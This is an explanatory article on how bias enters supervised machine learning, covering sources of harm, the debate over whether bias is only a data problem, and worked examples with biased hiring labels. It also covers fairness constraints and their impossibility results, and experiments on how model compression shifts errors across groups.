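# Bias in training data and learning bias in supervised machine learning: how discrimination gets encoded and why it is hard to detect

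## How supervised learning works and what bias means in it

Supervised machine learning builds software from examples instead of hand-written rules. A developer gathers records that each pair some inputs with a recorded answer, and a training procedure searches for a function that predicts the answer from the inputs. Banks use such functions to score loan applicants, employers use them to shortlist candidates, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The language models behind chatbots are trained with a version of the same procedure.

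The examples necessarily come from the past. If a company's managers used to mark women down, its records contain those lower ratings, and a function that predicts the records well will tend to mark women down too, although nobody wrote a rule that mentions sex. This is bias in the training data. Harm can also arise during training, when a developer's choices make a model much less accurate for some groups than for others, which is one meaning of "learning bias". Both are hard to spot because the fitted function in a modern system is usually a very long list of numbers, and nobody can tell how the system treats a group just by reading them.

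### From records to a decision

*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) follows an imaginary loan model from start to finish. The bank's team first decides which population the model is about, such as everyone in the state or everyone who has applied for a loan before. It then collects records on a sample of those people. The recorded inputs, such as income, occupation, debt history and number of credit cards, are the features. The recorded answer that the model must predict, such as whether the person paid back an earlier loan, is the label. Repayment is a proxy for creditworthiness, meaning a measurable stand-in for something that can't be measured directly.

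Next the team cleans the data by filling in missing credit histories, merging detailed job titles into broad categories and rescaling income to run from 0 to 1. With 1,000 examples, the team might use 600 for training, keep 100 for comparing candidate models and hold back 300 as a test set.

Training needs an objective, a quantity to minimise. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, write the usual form as

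f* = the function f in Ω that minimises Σᵢ (f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²

where xᵢ stands for the features of applicant i, yᵢ for the label (1 for repaid, 0 for not) and Ω for the set of functions under consideration, such as all neural networks of a certain design. Take an applicant who repaid. A prediction of 0.9 adds 0.01 to the sum, and a prediction of 0.2 adds 0.64. Training adjusts the function's numerical weights to bring the total down. Every applicant counts equally in that total, and it contains no term for how the errors fall across groups.

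The team trains several models, keeps the one that does best on the 100 held-back examples, and measures its performance once on the 300 test examples. The team also has to choose what to measure, because a single accuracy figure combines two kinds of error. Applicants worry about false negatives, where the model turns down someone who would have repaid, while lenders may worry more about false positives, where it approves someone who defaults.

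The bank then has to decide whom to approve. Baumann (2025) points out in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* that the basic difficulty is that nobody knows the true outcome when the decision is due, so the bank acts on a prediction. In the simplest case, it approves everyone whose score exceeds a fixed threshold. Some systems also require a minimum level of confidence, and Hellström and colleagues note that this can count against groups with few records, because less data normally makes a model less certain. A hiring model works the same way, with words from a résumé as features and perhaps a recruiter's rating as the label.

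Developers train language models this way too, except that nobody has to supply the labels by hand. The features are a stretch of text, and the label is the next word (strictly a token, which may be only part of a word). The model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the objective penalises it more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the actual next word. Learning any regular association in the text, including a tendency to write about one group in a certain way, helps to lower the error. In post-training, developers then train the model further on sample answers and on ratings of its output, so that it follows instructions and avoids unwanted text.

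### What "bias" refers to

In statistics, bias is a kind of error, and it can occur without anyone being wronged. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, gives the example of a survey whose sign-up sheet hangs near the top of a notice board, so tall people are more likely to sign. If the average height is 210 cm in the sample and 170 cm in the population, the estimate has a bias of 40 cm, caused by the way people entered the sample (selection bias).

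Inductive bias is a learning method's built-in preference for some functions over others that fit the data equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980 that learners cannot generalise without it. For example, suppose a bank records three yes-or-no features, which gives eight possible kinds of applicant, and its records cover six of them. Four functions match all six perfectly, since each of the two remaining kinds could either repay or default. For either unseen kind, two of these functions predict repayment and two predict default, so the learner needs something besides the records to choose between them, such as a preference for simple formulas. Hellström and colleagues explain that too weak a preference lets the model fit the noise in its examples, while too strong a one leaves it unable to fit even the real pattern.

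In public debate, "bias" usually means unfair treatment of groups. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum, whose 1996 definition Stinson takes up, hold that a system discriminates unfairly if it denies people a good or an opportunity on unreasonable or inappropriate grounds. On this view, a rule that looks neutral can still discriminate, depending on what people use it for. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned children to online classrooms alphabetically and then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. Stinson also once supervised an alphabetically sorted exam hall where almost all of the roughly 80 students were Asian and had names beginning with Z. Nobody there was disadvantaged, because the hall had the same desks and lighting as the others.

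A loan model is meant to approve some people and refuse others, so unequal treatment alone does not settle whether it is biased. Hellström and colleagues observe that refusing applicants with very low incomes is technically the same operation as refusing applicants because of their ethnicity. The difference is in what a society regards as unfair, which no formula can determine.

The term "learning bias" causes confusion because it has two meanings. Hellström and colleagues use it as another name for inductive bias, which every learner has and which is not in itself unfair. Suresh and Guttag use it for harm that arises when modelling choices, such as the objective or the size of the model, widen gaps in performance between groups or examples. A different choice might have reduced that harm.

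### Seven sources of harm

Suresh and Guttag open with an example of two invented colleagues. A medical researcher trains a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women. She retrains it with more records of women who had heart attacks, and it improves. Her co-worker builds a model that uses résumés and human ratings to predict who would make a good lab technician. It rates women as suitable much less often than men. He also collects many more examples of women, but this makes no difference.

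The medical model lacked data on women. The hiring model had a bad label. It predicted what raters thought of candidates, so more ratings of the same kind only confirmed the pattern. Extra data changes who is in the sample, but not how the recorded label relates to what it is supposed to measure. Testing may not expose the fault, because the test set usually contains the same kind of ratings. Hellström and colleagues argue more generally that if the "correct" answers are themselves biased human decisions, a model with equal error rates for two groups may be no less biased than the people it copies.

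"Biased data" is therefore too broad a diagnosis. Suresh and Guttag instead identify seven sources of harm, arranged by the stage at which each one enters.

| Source | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Historical bias | The records are accurate, but the world they describe is unequal | Numerical representations of words, computed from large collections of text, tie "nurse" to women and "engineer" to men |
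| Representation bias | The sample holds too few examples of some group | About 45% of the photographs in the ImageNet collection come from the United States and 1% from China; a model trained on it does worse at recognising bridegrooms in Pakistan or India |
| Measurement bias | A feature or label is a poor proxy, or a poorer one for some groups | Arrest stands in for crime, although police watch minority communities more closely |
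| Aggregation bias | One model serves groups for whom the same input means different things | A general language tool can mistake a local rapper's lyrics, in tweets by young people in Chicago, for aggression |
| Learning bias | Modelling choices widen gaps in performance | Compressing a model can cost the most accuracy on rare kinds of example |
| Evaluation bias | The benchmark does not resemble the people on whom the model will be used | Dark-skinned women make up 7.4% and 4.4% of two common face benchmarks, so failures on them barely lower the score |
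| Deployment bias | People use the model for something it was not built to do | A court uses a score that predicts reoffending to help set the length of a sentence |

The categories overlap, and a single system can have several of these biases at once. Telling them apart is useful because they need different repairs. More varied sampling can help with representation bias. Measurement bias calls for a better label or feature, and aggregation bias calls for a model that allows the groups to differ. For historical bias, a developer may have to sample unevenly on purpose, so that the data no longer matches the world.

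*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019), an earlier version of the framework, had only six entries and did not include learning bias. Between the two versions, people argued publicly over whether the learning step contributes to bias at all.

### Is bias only "a data problem"?

In June 2020 a programmer posted a demonstration of PULSE, a system that takes a blurred photograph and generates a sharp face that would look the same if blurred. Another user gave it a pixelated but recognisable photograph of Barack Obama, and it produced a white man's face. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He said the underlying network had learned from a collection of mostly white faces, and that the same system trained on pictures from Senegal would make everyone look African.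 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's ethical AI team, answered, "You can't just reduce harms to dataset bias." The Gradient, an online magazine, preserved the exchange.

LeCun's position was narrower than his first message suggested. The next day he wrote that he had never blamed *only* data, and listed five causes of societal bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective and the way people deploy it. He still held that data had become the main cause. Older systems relied on features that engineers designed by hand, whereas modern networks learn their own from raw inputs. He preferred to correct for bias by equalising how often each category appears during training. Another researcher, Alex Rubinsteyn, objected that this is an algorithmic choice too.

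The faces used to train PULSE were skewed, and the way it searched for a match seems to have made the skew worse. Its developers blamed racially unbalanced training data. When they retrained on more diverse faces, accuracy with respect to race ranged from 79 to 90 percent, according to The Batch's *Bias in Plain Sight, Apple's New AI, Amazon's Virtual Fitting Room*. But the artist Mario Klingemann got more non-white faces from the same pixelated image of Obama without any new data, by using the same kind of face generator and starting its search from different random points.

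The computer scientist Pedro Domingos went much further than LeCun in December 2020, describing algorithms as "mathematically incapable of bias" in an opinion piece quoted in *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms* (2020). This is plausible only if "algorithm" means mathematics detached from any task, since a model built for a task such as loan decisions has an objective that somebody chose.

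Hooker (2021), a researcher at Google Brain, gave the fullest reply in *Moving beyond "algorithmic bias is a data problem"*. Hooker argues that reweighting or resampling data requires a developer to know in advance which sensitive attributes matter and to have labels for those attributes and every proxy, which is seldom feasible for large collections of images or text. Developers also express a preference about how the model should behave when they choose its architecture, objective and training settings. Standard objectives reward overall accuracy, so a model can lose accuracy on uncommon examples with little penalty.

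Suppose 540 of 600 training examples come from one group and 60 from another. One function gets 27 of the larger group and 24 of the smaller group wrong, for 51 errors in all. Another gets 45 and 9 wrong, for 54 in all. An objective that counts every error equally selects the first function, which gets 40% of the smaller group wrong, compared with 15% for the second. This happens although every label is correct and no record is missing. Stinson treats maximising average accuracy as a design decision, one that makes sense when people cluster around a single middle and much less sense when they do not.

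Hooker cites experiments in which compressing a model, or training it to protect privacy, hurt under-represented groups most. She also worries that if people see bias as a data problem, those who design models can treat it as someone else's responsibility.

In most of her cases, the design choice does damage because some group is already scarce in the data, so a balanced dataset would presumably have reduced the damage. Her argument therefore does not show that data matters less than LeCun supposed. Stinson offers a case meant to isolate the model. When the pandemic cancelled Britain's A-level exams in 2020, an algorithm adjusted teachers' grades to fit each school's past results. A pupil at a school that had never produced an A* could not receive one, whatever the pupil's own record. Every school's history was in the data, and the unfairness came from how tightly the model tied pupils' grades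 to that history. This case refutes the claim that bias comes only from data, but it is weaker against LeCun's claim about networks that form their own features, because here someone had chosen to build the prediction around the school. How much each cause contributes is still disputed, and settling it takes experiments that hold the data fixed and vary the model.

### Harms of allocation and harms of representation

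Bias from any source can harm people in two ways. A harm of allocation occurs when a system withholds a resource or an opportunity from certain people, such as a loan or a place on a shortlist. A harm of representation occurs when a system stigmatises or stereotypes a group, even if it withholds nothing. In a 2017 lecture, the researcher Kate Crawford described harms of allocation as immediate and easy to quantify, and harms of representation as long-term, diffuse and difficult to formalise, a comparison that *Bias I* reproduces.

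One system can both deny people opportunities and spread stereotypes about them. In the 2019 version of their paper, Suresh and Guttag describe a search engine that shows more advertisements about criminal records when someone searches for African American names. If a lender sees those advertisements and rejects an applicant, the harm is one of allocation. Even if no lender sees them, the advertisements spread a stereotype. Most mathematical definitions of fairness concern decisions such as loans, where an auditor can count approvals and errors for each group, and are of little use for assessing the stereotype.

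## What mathematics shows about learning from flawed labels

Suresh and Guttag also express their framework in symbols, which makes it easier to see what training can and cannot correct. X stands for the qualities a decision should be based on, such as an applicant's skill, and Y for the outcome that matters, such as whether the applicant is suitable for the job. Nobody can observe X or Y directly, so the records contain proxies, X′ and Y′, such as the words on a résumé and a manager's rating. An employer wants a function that maps X to Y, but training can only fit one that maps X′ to Y′.

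With the squared-error objective described earlier, the best possible fit has a simple form. Among applicants with the same recorded features, the error is smallest when the prediction equals the share of them who have a positive label. Given enough data, a flexible model therefore approaches

f(x′) = P(Y′ = 1 | X′ = x′)

which is the probability of a positive record for someone with features x′. The true outcome Y does not appear in the formula. If the labels are systematically wrong, a model can fit them perfectly and still be wrong about Y.

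### A worked example: hiring from managers' ratings

Suppose that groups A and B have 1,000 applicants each, and that half of each group is suitable. Past managers rated 90% of the suitable people in A as good, but only 60% of the suitable people in B. They never rated an unsuitable person as good. The records therefore list 450 good applicants from A and 300 from B, which is 37.5% of all 2,000. (The example assumes that managers rated everyone. Real records usually lack outcomes for people whom the employer turned away, a separate problem called selective labels.)

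The only feature in the data is whether an applicant attended a certain university, U. Attendance has nothing to do with suitability, but 80% of A and only 20% of B went there.

| | From A | From B | Rated good | Share rated good | Truly suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attended U | 800 | 200 | 360 + 60 = 420 | 42% | 500 |
| Did not attend U | 200 | 800 | 90 + 240 = 330 | 33% | 500 |

A model trained on this data, with no column for group, predicts "good" with probability 0.42 for people who attended U and 0.33 for everyone else. If the employer takes the 1,000 applicants with the highest scores, it takes everyone who attended U, 800 from A and 200 from B. Of these, 500 are suitable, the same number a lottery would produce on average. But 42% of the chosen applicants are recorded as "good", compared with 37.5% of all applicants, so the model looks useful.

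University attendance predicts the ratings only because it is a proxy for group, which affected how managers rated people. The example is extreme, since real résumés also contain evidence of skill, and a model trained on them would normally choose better candidates than a lottery. The distortion would still be there, but it would be harder to see because it would be mixed with real evidence.

### Why the usual checks miss the fault

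Collecting more data makes the employer more confident in the wrong answer. With 100 applicants in each row of the table, the difference between 42% and 33% could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 in each row, the difference would be unmistakable, but it would still reflect only how managers rated the two groups.

A held-out test set has the same defect, because its labels come from the same managers. A model that ignores the university and predicts 0.375 for everyone has an average squared error of 0.2344 on the recorded labels. Adding the university lowers this to 0.2324, so a developer who compares the two models will keep the feature. But the feature increases the error measured against true suitability by exactly the same amount, about 0.002 per applicant, from 0.2656 to 0.2677.

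Checking the predictions separately for each group can even suggest bias against the wrong group. The average prediction is about 0.40 for A, where managers rated 45% as good, and about 0.35 for B, where they rated 30% as good. An auditor who trusts the ratings would conclude that the model scores A too low and B too high. Comparing how many people the employer picks does reveal a large gap, 80% of A against 20% of B, but the auditor cannot tell from this comparison whether the gap comes from the managers or from the applicants.

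Another common response is to delete the group column to keep the model from discriminating. The data in this example never included that column. If it had, the model would have predicted 0.45 for everyone in A and 0.30 for everyone in B, and all 1,000 places would have gone to A. Leaving the column out therefore made the gap smaller, but a large gap remained. Deleting the university as well would close the gap in this example, but it would also leave the model no basis for choosing. In real data, many features are slightly related to group, and some of them also matter for the job. For example, years of programming experience are relevant to a programming job and differ between men and women.

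Blindness to group membership also makes the bias harder to correct. If an analyst found out that managers had recognised 90% of the suitable people in A and 60% of those in B, dividing 0.45 by 0.9 and 0.30 by 0.6 would give the correct figure of 0.5 for both groups. The analyst needs to know who belongs to which group to make this correction.

### How removing features makes group membership informative

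Leaving information out can cause trouble even if every label is correct. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, study an employer or a college that ranks applicants by their true productivity. Productivity depends only on an applicant's features, so two people with the same features are equally productive whatever their group. One group is disadvantaged in the sense that fewer of its members have the features that go with high productivity. (Strictly, the ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged people must rise with each step up in productivity.)

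The employer then simplifies by sorting applicants into cells according to only some of their features and giving everyone in a cell the cell's average score. Dropping a variable or using a short decision tree does this. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's example is a college that stops reading admissions essays. Suppose, with invented numbers, that applicants with strong essays are worth 80 points to the college and those with weak essays 40, and that 60% of advantaged applicants write strong essays compared with 30% of disadvantaged ones. A college that reads the essays learns nothing more from an applicant's group. Once it stops reading them, the advantaged group averages 64 points and the disadvantaged group 52, so a college that cares only about productivity now has a reason to prefer advantaged applicants.

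Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that when a simplification ignores group and puts applicants of different productivity in the same cell, splitting the cells by group always raises the average productivity of those admitted and lowers the share who come from the disadvantaged group. They connect the result to a field experiment by Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr on "ban the box" rules, which stop employers from asking applicants about criminal records. Racial gaps in callbacks grew after the rules took effect. One interpretation is that employers relied more on race when they could no longer see criminal records.

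A more surprising theorem in the paper is that for any simple rule of this kind, there is a more complicated one that does at least as well on both average productivity and the disadvantaged group's share at every admission rate, and strictly better on both at some rate. In the essay example, the college could pick out disadvantaged applicants with strong essays and admit them first.

This is not a general argument for complicated models. The improved rule may rank a disadvantaged applicant above an advantaged one with identical features, which the law may forbid if the groups are races, for example. Kleinberg and Mullainathan answer that disadvantage often refers to things like geography, which admissions offices may openly consider. They also give a case in which, at one particular admission rate, a simple rule admits a larger share of disadvantaged people than a ranking by exact productivity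 does. So the intuition that simple rules are fairer is sometimes right when the only alternative is the exact ranking. The theorems also assume that each cell's average is correct, so they do not cover the hiring example, where the ratings are wrong.

### When a fairness constraint can undo the bias

Developers can add a fairness requirement to training, which limits the procedure to functions that meet it. This normally lowers accuracy because it rules out some functions. If the labels are biased, though, the only accuracy lost may be accuracy at reproducing the bias. Blum and Stangl (2019) prove in *Recovering from Biased Data* that, under certain assumptions, one such requirement leads the learner to the function that is most accurate on the true labels, even though it trains only on the biased ones.

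The requirement is equal opportunity: the rule must accept the same share of the people labelled good in each group. Suppose that group A has 2,700 members and group B has 900. The best available rule accepts half of the people in each group. Two-thirds of the people it accepts are truly good, as are one-third of those it rejects. The records for A are complete and correct, but two-thirds of the good cases in B are missing from the records.

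| | Records of people the best rule accepts | Records of people the best rule rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 900 good, 450 bad | 450 good, 900 bad |
| Group B | 100 good, 150 bad | 50 good, 300 bad |

Among the members of B whom the best rule accepts, recorded bad cases now outnumber recorded good ones, so a learner that minimises recorded errors will reject all of B. This produces 1,050 recorded errors (900 in A and 150 in B), while the best rule produces 1,100. Under equal opportunity, however, a rule that rejects everyone in B must also reject everyone in A, where the records are accurate, and this raises the total to 1,500. The best rule meets the requirement because it accepts two-thirds of the recorded good cases in both groups, and it now has the fewest recorded errors of any rule allowed.

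The general theorem also allows for mislabelling. Let r be the share of the population in B, and η the probability that a person's true label differs from what the best rule predicts. The records keep a fraction β₊ of the good cases in B and β₋ of the bad ones, and then a fraction ν of the remaining good cases get the label "bad". Equal opportunity recovers the best rule if

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0

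(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0

The upper inequality ensures that the best rule does better on the records than rejecting everybody, and the lower one ensures that it does better than accepting everybody. Both hold however severe the bias is if B is at most a quarter of the population and η is below one-third, provided that some cases of each kind remain and some good ones keep their label. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) shows that both inequalities are also necessary for recovery.

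They also give a formula that helps explain why recovery is possible at all. If a member of B with certain features has a true probability q of being good, the probability in the biased records is

q′ = (1 − ν)q / ((1 − c)q + c), where c = β₋/β₊

In the hiring example, nothing is missing from B, so c = 1 and q′ = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30. Because a larger q always gives a larger q′, the biased records still give the correct ranking within B, and only comparisons between B and A are wrong. Setting a separate threshold for each group can correct this.

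The choice of requirement matters a great deal. Blum and Stangl compare equal opportunity with three alternatives:

- Equalised odds adds the condition that the rule must accept the same share of the people labelled bad in each group. It copes with missing records but not with mislabelled ones. If some good members of B have the label "bad", the best rule accepts more "bad" people from B than from A, so the requirement excludes it.
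- Demographic parity requires the rule to accept the same share of each group. Suppose the best rule is perfect and accepts half of each group. If half of B's good cases go missing, it accepts only a third of B's remaining records, and the requirement excludes it. Sharma and Deshpande work out exact conditions under which demographic parity does succeed.
- Reweighting gives the good cases in B extra weight until their share matches A's. It can correct either kind of bias alone, but not always both together.

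The failure of reweighting also shows how hard a fault in the data can be to detect. Suppose B has 400 members, of whom 100 are good, and a quarter of A is good as well. Two-thirds of the 300 bad cases in B are missing from the records, and managers label half of the good ones bad. The records for B then contain 50 people labelled good and 150 labelled bad. A quarter of B still appears to be good, the same share as in A, so reweighting changes nothing. An auditor who compared the two groups' records would find no gap, even though half of the good people in B have the wrong label.

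These results depend on strong assumptions. The records for A must be correct, which already fails in the hiring example because managers also overlooked 10% of the suitable people in A. The two groups must have the same share of truly good cases and be equally predictable. The data must be unlimited, and the rule must be able to use group membership or infer it from other features. Most importantly, good cases in B must vanish or change label at random. If managers marked down mothers more than other women, the records might no longer rank women correctly among themselves, and separate thresholds would not be enough. Sharma and Deshpande relax some of the assumptions about the population, for example by letting the noise in the true labels vary from person to person, up to a limit.

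### Fairness criteria that conflict when groups differ

Blum and Stangl assume equal base rates, meaning that the same share of each group is truly good. If base rates differ, several reasonable definitions of fairness contradict each other. This emerged from a dispute over COMPAS, a score American courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have been rated high-risk. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups.

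Both descriptions were accurate. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains why with one equation, which holds for any yes-or-no prediction:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here p is the base rate. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend, which Northpointe wanted to be equal across groups. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders rated high-risk, and the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders rated low-risk. In ProPublica's data from Broward County, Florida, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants had a recorded new offence within two years. Suppose a score had a PPV of 0.60 and an FNR of 0.35 for both groups. The equation then gives a false positive rate of 45% for black defendants and 28% for white defendants. To make these rates equal, the developer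 has to let the PPV or the FNR differ between the groups.

Chouldechova estimates that if the positive predictive value (PPV) for black defendants were held at the white group's 0.591, the score would have to miss about 70% of black reoffenders to bring black defendants' false positive rate down to the white level. She suggests that letting the PPV differ between the groups may be preferable in some cases.

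Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a similar result for scores that are probabilities. They consider three conditions. The score must be calibrated in each group, so that 70% of the people in the group with a score of 0.7 turn out positive. The people who turn out positive must have the same average score in both groups, and the same must hold for the people who turn out negative.

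The core of the proof is short. Let b be a group's base rate, x the average score of its negatives and y the average score of its positives. Calibration makes the average score in the whole group equal to b, so

(1 − b)x + by = b, which rearranges to (1 − b)x = b(1 − y)

The other two conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the equation can hold for both groups only if x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. The three conditions are therefore compatible only when prediction is perfect or base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues show that meeting the conditions even approximately requires nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. The theorem applies to any scores, including those assigned by human judges.

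Neither result depends on where the labels came from, so a trade-off that seems unavoidable may be a product of the labels. In the hiring example, the recorded base rates are 45% and 30%, so the criteria conflict when measured against the records. The true base rates are equal, so the criteria need not conflict when measured against true suitability. Errors in the records can also hide a real difference in base rates, and with it a real trade-off.

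Chouldechova raises this problem about her own analysis. Her data records reoffending only when the offender is caught, and the FBI reported that police had cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If offenders from one group are more likely to be caught, comparisons of error rates may be misleading. This possibility leaves open how much of the recorded difference of 12 percentage points is real, but it does not show that the difference is false.

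### Whether a recorded gap is real

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, argue that any method for making fair decisions depends on an answer to this question, usually an unstated one. They distinguish the construct space of people's true qualities from the observed space of measurements. Nobody can observe the construct space, so people have to make an assumption about it, and Friedler and colleagues describe two. Under "what you see is what you get", measurements closely reflect the true qualities. Under "we're all equal", groups have essentially the same distribution of true qualities, so a recorded gap must come from the measurement. *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews* (2018) states both assumptions compactly. In this section's notation, the first is that Y′ = Y, and the second is that Y is statistically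 independent of group.

The managers' ratings fit either assumption or a mixture of the two. Each row of this table describes a possible case in which managers rate exactly 45% of A and 30% of B as good. The last two columns give the expected number of suitable people among 1,000 hires, depending on whether the employer follows the model or takes 500 people from each group at random.

| What is true | Suitable in A and B | Share of suitable people whom managers recognise | Hiring by the model (800 A, 200 B) | Hiring 500 from each group |
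|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups are equal | 50%, 50% | 90%, 60% | 500 | 500 |
| Ratings are correct | 45%, 30% | 100%, 100% | 420 | 375 |
| Some of both | 50%, 40% | 90%, 75% | 480 | 450 |

The three worlds produce identical records, so no method can distinguish them from those records, however large the dataset. The consequences of a wrong assumption differ, though. If the groups are equal and the employer trusts the ratings, group B loses 300 places and the employer gains nothing. If the ratings are correct and the employer assumes equality, it hires 45 fewer suitable people.

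Taking measurements at face value is reasonable when the outcome is fairly direct, such as whether a defendant appeared in court. Friedler and colleagues associate this worldview with individual fairness, the principle that similar people should receive similar decisions. If the groups really differ, forcing equal results can make some people lose out to less qualified members of another group. But the hiring model would be unfair to individuals even if the ratings were correct. In that case, 300 people in B would be suitable, and the model would pass over 240 of them because of the university they attended.

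The case for assuming equality is strongest when independent evidence supports it. Blum and Stangl point to offences that occur at similar rates in different groups but lead to very different arrest rates. Friedler and colleagues cite research finding that verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admissions test, work differently for African American students, which casts doubt on whether the questions validly measure ability. A moral version of this worldview does not require the groups to be equal at present. It holds that a decision should not count a group's lower results against its members if those results come from circumstances outside their control, such as poor schools. Whether a college accepts this version might depend on whether it aims to be a social equaliser or to reward achievement up to the date of application, and data cannot settle which aim is right.

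The choice of worldview also determines which methods are suitable. Friedler and colleagues prove that making group outcomes equal prevents discrimination if the groups are truly equal, but is unfair to individuals if the measurements are accurate. Treating people with the same records alike has the opposite problem, since it passes on any bias in the records. In mixed cases, where groups differ and the measurements exaggerate the difference, neither method is guaranteed to work. Mixed cases may well be common, because discrimination in schooling can create real differences in skill while discrimination at work distorts how managers rate it.

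To find out which world it is in, the employer needs evidence that does not depend on the managers' ratings. It could give a work test, marked without names, to the applicants whom managers did not rate as good. If the groups are equal, about 9% of these applicants in A (50 of 550) and about 29% in B (200 of 700) are suitable. If the ratings are correct, none are suitable in either group. In the mixed world, the figures are 9% and 14%. A good enough test would quickly let the employer tell which of the three worlds it is in. But the test result would also be a proxy for suitability, and the employer would have to establish that the test works equally well for both groups.

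## Training experiments on how objectives and model choices distribute errors

Averaging errors over all examples can favour a larger group, as the earlier example of 600 people showed, and a penalty for complexity can add to the effect. Suppose a developer has 1,000 correctly labelled training examples, 950 from a majority and 50 from a minority, and training can produce one of two rules. The complex rule is right about everyone, while the simple rule is right about the whole majority but wrong about 60% of the minority, or 30 errors in total (3% of all examples).

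The complex rule makes fewer errors, but many objectives also add a penalty for complexity to discourage a model from fitting the noise in its examples. If the penalty is 1% for the simple rule and 5% for the complex one, errors and penalty add up to 4% for the simple rule and 5% for the complex one, so the simple rule is chosen. The complex rule is chosen instead if the objective gives the two groups equal weight, or if it counts only errors in the group that has the most.

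| What the objective counts | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Average error over all examples | 3% + 1% = 4% | 0% + 5% = 5% |
| Average of the two groups' error rates | 30% + 1% = 31% | 0% + 5% = 5% |
| Error rate of the worse-off group | 60% + 1% = 61% | 0% + 5% = 5% |

With these penalties, the ordinary average favours the simple rule whenever the minority makes up less than a fifteenth of the examples. The developer would see 97% accuracy and might have no reason to look further.

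Even without an explicit penalty in the objective, other parts of training can have a similar effect. Gradient descent, the standard training method, repeatedly adjusts the model's weights in the direction that reduces the error fastest. It tends to find simple patterns before complicated ones, an inductive bias known as simplicity bias. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses an idealised case in which a genuine feature and an easier shortcut both predict the label, but the shortcut gives the wrong answer for a minority. At the start of training, the model's score for the correct answer changes at the rate R_c + R_s for the majority and R_c − R_s for the minority, where R_c is the influence of the genuine feature and R_s that of the shortcut. If the shortcut's influence is stronger, the first steps of training make the model better than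 chance on the majority and worse than chance on the minority.

Researchers keep the data fixed and vary the model or its training to find out how much such choices matter in practice.

### Compressing a model

Developers often compress a trained network so that it fits on a phone or costs less to run. Pruning removes the weights closest to zero, and quantisation stores each weight with fewer bits. *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models* (Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues, 2020) tested both methods on a network that classifies photographs of celebrities by whether the person has blond hair. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men 0.85%. The researchers trained 30 networks at each level of compression to reduce the effect of chance differences between training runs.

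Pruning 95% of the weights lowered overall accuracy only from 94.7% to 93.4%, but error rates changed differently for men and women.

| | Men, full network | Men, pruned | Women, full network | Women, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-blond people labelled blond | 0.93% | 1.39% | 4.12% | 4.39% |
| Blond people labelled non-blond | 62.65% | 67.92% | 19.09% | 26.78% |
| All errors | 2.37% | 2.95% | 7.15% | 8.92% |

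The table shows that a loss of 1.3 points in overall accuracy can conceal a much larger loss for one group, here 7.7 points for blond women. It doesn't show that pruning always hurts the smaller group most. Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression amplifies existing bias against under-represented groups, and they cite the first row, where the rate rose by half for men and by 6% for women. Among older men it doubled, from 1.12% to 2.25%. But these are relative increases in very small numbers, and the second row shows the opposite pattern, with a rise of 40% for women and 8% for men. Total errors rose by about a quarter for both sexes.

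The most serious failure predated pruning. The full network missed 63% of blond men, yet its total error rate was lower for men than for women because so few men were blond. Anyone auditing the network by comparing only total error rates by sex would have concluded that it worked better for men.

Compression can also help an auditor find such cases. Hooker and colleagues picked out the images that most of the pruned networks classified differently from most of the full ones. At 95% pruning, they found 5,057. Accuracy on these images was only about 40 to 53%, depending on the level of pruning, and rare attributes were over-represented among them. An auditor can use this method without records of anyone's sex or age, but a person still has to look at the images and work out what they have in common.

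Compressing language models does not consistently increase or reduce bias either. *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports more stereotyping and unfairness after quantisation but less toxic text, and cites earlier work in which some forms of pruning reduced bias. In *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (2026), Hua, Lotfi and Chen help to explain these conflicting results. They quantised ten models in five ways each and compared the answers to the same questions before and after. Only 11.4% of the changes in average bias scores were statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and those went in both directions. Yet on two multiple-choice tests, 13 to 14% of individual answers changed even where the average score did not change significantly. Answers the model had been uncertain about were 3 to 11 times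 as likely to change as confident ones, presumably because a small disturbance can reverse a near-tie. Bias rose by up to 18.6% for some groups and fell by up to 14.1% for others, so the changes did not cancel out within each group.

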